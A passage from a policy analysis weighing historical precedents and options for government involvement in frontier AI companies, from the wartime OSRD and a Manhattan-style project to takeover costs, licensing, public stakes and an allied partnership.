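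The privatization argument is less convincing for the general models that run inside Maven, because private investors paid for them and the government had no comparable program to hand over. The government arguably chose not to build one, but that is a different failure from giving away something the public had financed. Dependence on the models also differs in practice from dependence on Maven, since replacing Claude within Maven means testing another company's model, while replacing Maven itself means rebuilding the system that holds the data.

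Evidence for the privatization reading would be a decline in federal staff able to test AI systems, more private ownership of publicly funded platforms, and contract renewals without competition. The reading would be weaker if agencies trained their own models and could move data between suppliers cheaply. The Genesis Mission's plans for public scientific models would be a step in that direction, but Congress has so far declined to fund them fully.

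Soft nationalization and privatization can happen at the same time. The government can gain power over whether a company may sell a model while losing its own ability to build, repair or even understand the AI it uses.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

A fifth precedent, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), may fit part of present practice better than any of the other four. OSRD was the wartime agency under Vannevar Bush that started the atomic research and later passed it to the Army. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people looking for a wartime example too often choose the Manhattan Project and overlook the agency behind it. They apply the lesson to pandemics and climate change, where many problems need attention at once, and do not discuss AI.

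The OSRD spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts, on subjects from radar and rockets to penicillin and malaria. It built few laboratories of its own and hired universities and companies that already had the people and equipment. Leading civilian scientists ran its divisions, which took ideas from the military, allied governments and their own members, and paid for rival approaches to the same problem where the science was uncertain. Contractors promised to investigate a question and report by a certain date, and usually started work before the contract was ready. The "other transaction" agreements of 2025 are similarly flexible, although they are supposed to produce a prototype.

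The OSRD's patent dispute resembles the present situation even more closely. At first the OSRD reserved the right to decide who would own any invention made under its contracts. Several companies refused these terms because they had built up their knowledge with their own money and might have lost control of an existing product over a small government-funded change to it. AI companies face the same risk when the Pentagon pays to fine-tune a model. After long negotiations, the OSRD let such contractors patent their inventions and took a free license for national defense. It tried but failed to extend the license to all government uses. It kept the right to decide ownership where the government had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as in the radar laboratory at MIT.

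These two clauses fit the present arrangements fairly well. The first would suit a Pentagon contract to adapt a company's model, and the second would suit a discovery made with a national laboratory's machines and data. Neither clause was a complete answer, and it would be harder to decide how much the government had contributed to a trained model than to a radar set.

The comparison fails on money and authority. The OSRD paid its contractors' costs, including overhead, from an effectively unlimited budget. The Genesis Mission depends partly on gifts from companies and has had to ask Congress for funds it did not get. Anthropic's cash alone is more than ten times the OSRD's total wartime spending, adjusted to 2022 dollars. The OSRD could also draw on the country's best scientists. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of leading US physicists had taken part in its research,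 whereas many of today's leading AI researchers work for the companies the government would have to direct.

Gross and Sampat also caution that much of the OSRD's history comes from people who ran it and wanted to influence science policy after the war. They think the model suits acute crises best. But competition in AI has no obvious end at which an emergency agency could close. The OSRD would be a stronger precedent if the Energy Department had steady funding, used its own scientists to choose the problems, paid several companies to try different solutions and helped agencies use the results. The first 278 Genesis team awards are a modest start to funding outside teams. A programme that mainly distributed donated computing would have the OSRD's breadth but little of its power to decide what work gets done.

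## Could an AI company be moved into one of the older models?

Congress could bring AI development closer to any of the older models, but each would need different laws and very different amounts of money. Proposals since 2024 range from a testing laboratory costing tens of millions of dollars a year to public ownership of companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

### A state-led project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts its "Manhattan Project-like program" first among ten key recommendations. The specific steps look more like a very large purchasing programme than the secret government plants the name suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under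 the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers filled those orders first. The recommendation does not mention taking over a company or owning its models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in a June 2024 essay that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every task, could arrive before 2030. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his prediction that, after a shocking demonstration or an attack, officials would seriously consider ideas that now seem outrageous, including nationalizing AI research. The voluntary White House accord of 2026 fell far short of nationalization.

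Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. They concluded that the Energy Department should supervise it and private companies should build it. Most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run the work day to day, because AI changes quickly and managers have to commit people and money fast. The department would concentrate on security, on keeping the models under control, and on who may give them orders. In a footnote, Harris and Harris suggest that a group of federally funded research centers could oversee the work.

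Congress would have to fund the project, preferably with money that does not expire at the end of each year. Harris and Harris did not expect Congress to cover the full cost. The largest cloud companies were due to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress sets annually. The government would therefore pay for security and oversight, while investors would fund the models and profit from any that were safe to sell. Under DuPont's contract, by contrast, the government covered the costs of the work and the company gave up almost all profit.

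A project of this size could not be secret, because its power consumption would reveal it. Harris and Harris accept that China would probably speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project. They reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same response and have weaker defences. That is a good argument for protecting AI companies better, but a weaker one for combining them, since the government could impose security standards on separate companies. Harris and Harris also claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, but this is hard to check because the claim relies heavily on unnamed sources and parts of the text are blacked out.

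### What a project or a takeover would cost

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, scales the Manhattan Project's budget to today's economy. At its peak the project cost 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year now. The table compares that sum with the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 (reported by Tom's Hardware) and with the value of two AI companies.

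| Item | Amount | Multiple of $122 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion a year | 1 |
| Apollo programme, peak year | $244 billion a year | 2 |
| Four technology companies, capital spending planned for 2026 | $725 billion a year | 5.9 |
| OpenAI, valuation sought in autumn 2026 | $1.4 trillion, once | 11.5 |
| Anthropic, at the close of its first trading day | $1.75 trillion, once | 14.3 |

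The four companies planned to spend a share of the economy almost six times the Manhattan Project's at its peak, although some of that money goes to ordinary cloud services. A government project on the wartime scale would add about a sixth to their spending. In 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a project with an Apollo-sized budget could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Much of the gain would come from putting the country's AI chips under one organisation, which would give the largest project four to five times as much computing even without new power plants. But those chips already serve paying customers, so the government would have to buy out those customers, outbid them or order their suppliers to put the project first.

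The President probably could not take over a company by order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Courts still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman's case was weak because Congress had considered and rejected, five years earlier, a power to seize plants in labor disputes. A new statute could give a president the authority that Truman lacked.

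The government would still have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure that compensation by market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That price can move quickly. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its shares in November, $2.01 trillion when trading opened and about $1.75 trillion at the close that day. The drop between opening and close, about $260 billion, was more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak budget in today's terms.

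The government might pay less if it took only a copy of the model weights, but it would still have to pay something. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so a company could claim for the value its weights lost once others had them. Taking over a whole company for a few years could also be expensive. During the Second World War the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha, and by the time it gave the laundry back, the customers had gone elsewhere. In 1949 the Court held that the government owed the owner for any loss in the value of that customer base, as well as for the use of the building.

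A purchase would at least give the government something of value. If it borrowed $1.75 trillion at an assumed 4 percent, it would owe $70 billion a year in interest. The company's future profits might cover part of that, if enough of the business survived the takeover to make any.

The main worry is losing staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former engineer at a leading AI company, imagines a government that gradually forces its way into one. A few senior researchers leave, others stop working late, and security clearances divide the remaining teams. The government gets the model it demanded, but within months competitors have a better one. This is a thought experiment that assumes the government always wins in court, but the mechanism is plausible. Most employees at Los Alamos stayed when its operator changed because the work stayed there, whereas an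 AI researcher can do similar work for a nearby rival, and California law does not let employers prevent it.

This protection may not last, according to the essay, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that needs only a few executives and its machines would be easier to take over than one that depends on hundreds of researchers.

Customers can leave as well. A foreign bank or ministry that accepts an American company as a supplier may not accept one that the American government owns. A government that bought an AI company would also take on its contracts for rented computers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments to Amazon, Google and other partners at nearly $900 billion. The Army avoided this problem at Hanford by owning the plant.

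### A public laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research center under the Commerce Department. Its staff would measure what existing models can do, look for security flaws, help write technical standards and advise on export controls. They might train small models for experiments, but the center would not build models to compete with OpenAI's or Google's.

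This makes the laboratory cheap. A pilot with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. In 2026, the four technology companies planned to spend that much on capital roughly every hour and a half.

The Commerce Department could set up the center under existing rules, but Congress would have to provide steady funding. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, long enough for several new generations of AI models to appear. For example, the department announced its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and signed the contract with MITRE in September 2014.

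The Commerce Department already has a small office for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and other agencies' research centers work on AI. According to the proposal, however, the existing centers have different missions, and the testing office is subject to federal pay and hiring rules. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. A research center could pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as AI companies, so it would also have to offer the freedom to publish to attract people.

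A more serious weakness is that the laboratory might not have access to models before their release. Researchers can test a model after its release, as most published studies do, but by then the public is already using it. To examine models earlier, the laboratory would need the companies' permission or a law giving it the right to enter. The laboratory could still make the government a better customer and regulator, because officials would have their own measurements to check against what the companies tell them.

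### Regulation like a utility's

The telephone commissions set prices, but current proposals for AI concentrate on safety. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, calls on Congress to require licences and independent testing for the most advanced models, make developers liable for harm, and ensure that money is available to pay for it. The article argues that insurance and lawsuits work only when a company can pay for the damage afterwards, and that because nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, a public body must be able to stop a dangerous model before its release.

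*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could develop. At first, companies would notify the government before a very large training run and submit an assessment of its risks. Later, they would need approval to begin the run, and they would have to meet stricter security rules and let auditors check how their data centers were used. Finally, a regulator could block the release of a model that failed independent tests. The rules would apply only above a certain amount of computing, so they would affect a handful of companies. A company that broke them could lose the right to buy advanced chips.

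Congress would have to pass a law and create or expand an agency to carry it out. The cost to the public would be modest compared with that of a takeover, because the companies would pay for much of the testing and lose income while they waited for approval.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Those past calls don't settle whether AI needs such control, but they are a reason to ask for evidence of a particular danger before creating a licence. Licensing could also protect established companies, which can afford the paperwork when a newcomer may not. Belfield answers that anyone able to pay for such a large training run can also afford to comply, but this holds only while dangerous models remain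 expensive to train.

Price regulation would fit AI less well. A commission would presumably set a price per token, the fragment of text by which companies charge for their models. Suppose a company rents computers for $20 billion a year. Under the formula that regulators used for AT&T, rent is an operating cost, so customers repay it and shareholders earn nothing on it. If the company instead bought similar computers for $60 billion and wrote them off over four years, customers would pay $15 billion in depreciation and, at an 8 percent return, another $4.8 billion in the first year. Customers would pay about the same total, but shareholders would earn $4.8 billion. The formula would therefore encourage AI companies to own even more equipment. Price regulation would also be hard to justify while several companies compete on price.

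Utilities have also traditionally had to serve every lawful customer on equal terms, and imposing that duty on AI companies would have a larger effect. It could stop an AI company from cutting off a competitor's software or favouring its own. It could also require a company to accept lawful military uses when the government is the customer, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do. Congress would therefore have to decide whether a safety restriction is a legitimate condition of service or an unfair refusal.

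### Defense contracting under the full rules

The Pentagon could treat AI companies more like Lockheed Martin by using ordinary contracts instead of other transaction agreements. Congress would also have to reverse the exemptions it gave nontraditional contractors in December 2025 and narrow the exemption for commercial products, which covers most of what AI companies sell.

A developer would then have to show what its model cost. Suppose it spends $10 billion on training a general model, and the Pentagon provides 1 percent of its revenue but uses 3 percent of its computing. The Pentagon's share of the training cost would be $100 million if divided by revenue and $300 million if divided by computing. The cost accounting standards would require the company to keep using the method it chose, but they would not make it obvious which method to choose.

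Under the usual data rules, the Pentagon would get only limited rights in a general model that investors had paid for, so it usually could not pass the model to a rival for retraining. It could claim wider rights in a military version that it had helped to finance. The contract would also have to list the weights, test results, software and training data that the company must deliver. The company would probably keep its method for training the original model, as weapons makers keep their manufacturing data.

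The Pentagon could obtain unlimited rights by paying for a whole model from the start. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading training run cost $10 million to $100 million if the company spread the price of its computers over their working life, and closer to $1 billion in total. He expected the cost of a run to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. The $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 would probably have covered a model of its own at the 2024 price, but the Pentagon could not have matched the companies' spending for long.

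If the companies declined these terms, the Pentagon could apply the full rules only to models developed specifically for military use and keep buying ordinary versions on commercial terms. That would avoid auditing a company's whole business for the sake of one small customer, but the dispute over rights in a fine-tuned model would remain.

### Shares for the public

The government could own part of an AI company without running it. In 2025 it acquired about 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of it already set aside for grants to the company, and took no board seat. When TIME asked President Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026)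 reported that in June he had described such a stake as a partnership with the public and said "It would be a beautiful thing".

The same percentage would cost far more today. At the close of Anthropic's first trading day, 9.9 percent of the company was worth about $173 billion. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, a stake that would be worth $70 billion at the valuation it sought. If OpenAI donated the shares, the government would not need money from Congress, but it might need a law allowing it to keep and manage them.

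Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes his bill, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the shares in a fund and could vote against decisions it thought harmful. Sanders values the fund at almost $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent a year would provide about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American.

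Among supporters on the left, Sanders says that the gains from AI should go to everyone and that the public needs a say in how companies use it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not control. The argument for sharing the gains supports a large public fund even if AI turns out to be fairly safe, but a fund without votes would not give the public control.

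Some company leaders accept the argument for sharing wealth. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, and AP describes Anthropic as open to similar ideas. But CoinGape cites a Reuters source who said in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Offering a small stake may also win a company political support and make a 50 percent tax less likely, while leaving the founders in control.

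TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the Sanders bill virtually no chance of passing and notes that Norway's public fund, which Sanders admires, holds no more than 10 percent of any listed company. If the bill did pass, shareholders would almost certainly argue in court that a tax of half a company's stock is a taking without compensation. A household or school that relied on the yearly payments would suffer if AI stocks crashed, although Sanders says that taxpayers cannot lose money because they would not buy the shares. Companies that make losses seldom pay dividends, so the fund might also have to sell shares to make the payments.

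Public ownership creates a conflict of interest even when the stake is small. The official who decides whether to delay a risky model would know that the delay could reduce the value of the government's shares. An agency choosing between suppliers might favour the one the government partly owns. These conflicts would exist under either party, though Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks the administration's stakes mainly as hypocrisy from politicians who used to denounce socialism. An independent fund would reduce the conflict, provided the president could not easily dismiss its managers.

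### A partnership with allies

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies build the most advanced models together. His precedent is the F-35, for which allied governments paid part of the cost and received work and access according to their contributions. His paper, written in 2024 and put online in July 2025, rejects outright nationalization because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would meet fierce legal and political resistance.

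The partners would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, then build a shared data center in the United States and train one leading model. If that went well, they would build larger data centers and bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Washington would provide land, permits, power and security, and companies would do most of the technical work and share the profits. Congress and the allied parliaments would have to approve the money, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies would probably also need protection from antitrust law, since they are competitors.

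Allies would contribute chipmaking capacity as well as money. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Belfield argues that a project with several governments would also be harder for one leader to misuse and less alarming to China than a purely American one. However, he expects the United States to make the final decisions after consulting the others, so protection against misuse would depend mostly on allies being willing to complain or leave. They might hesitate to do either if they relied on American troops for their defence.

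Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is also a discouraging example, because it ran far over budget and behind schedule. A pilot project would let the partners stop before they had spent most of the money. Stopping would be harder in the later stages, because chip makers might sell their best products first, and eventually only, to the partnership. A company that had declined to join could then no longer compete, and the allies would have created a monopoly like AT&T's before deciding who would regulate it.
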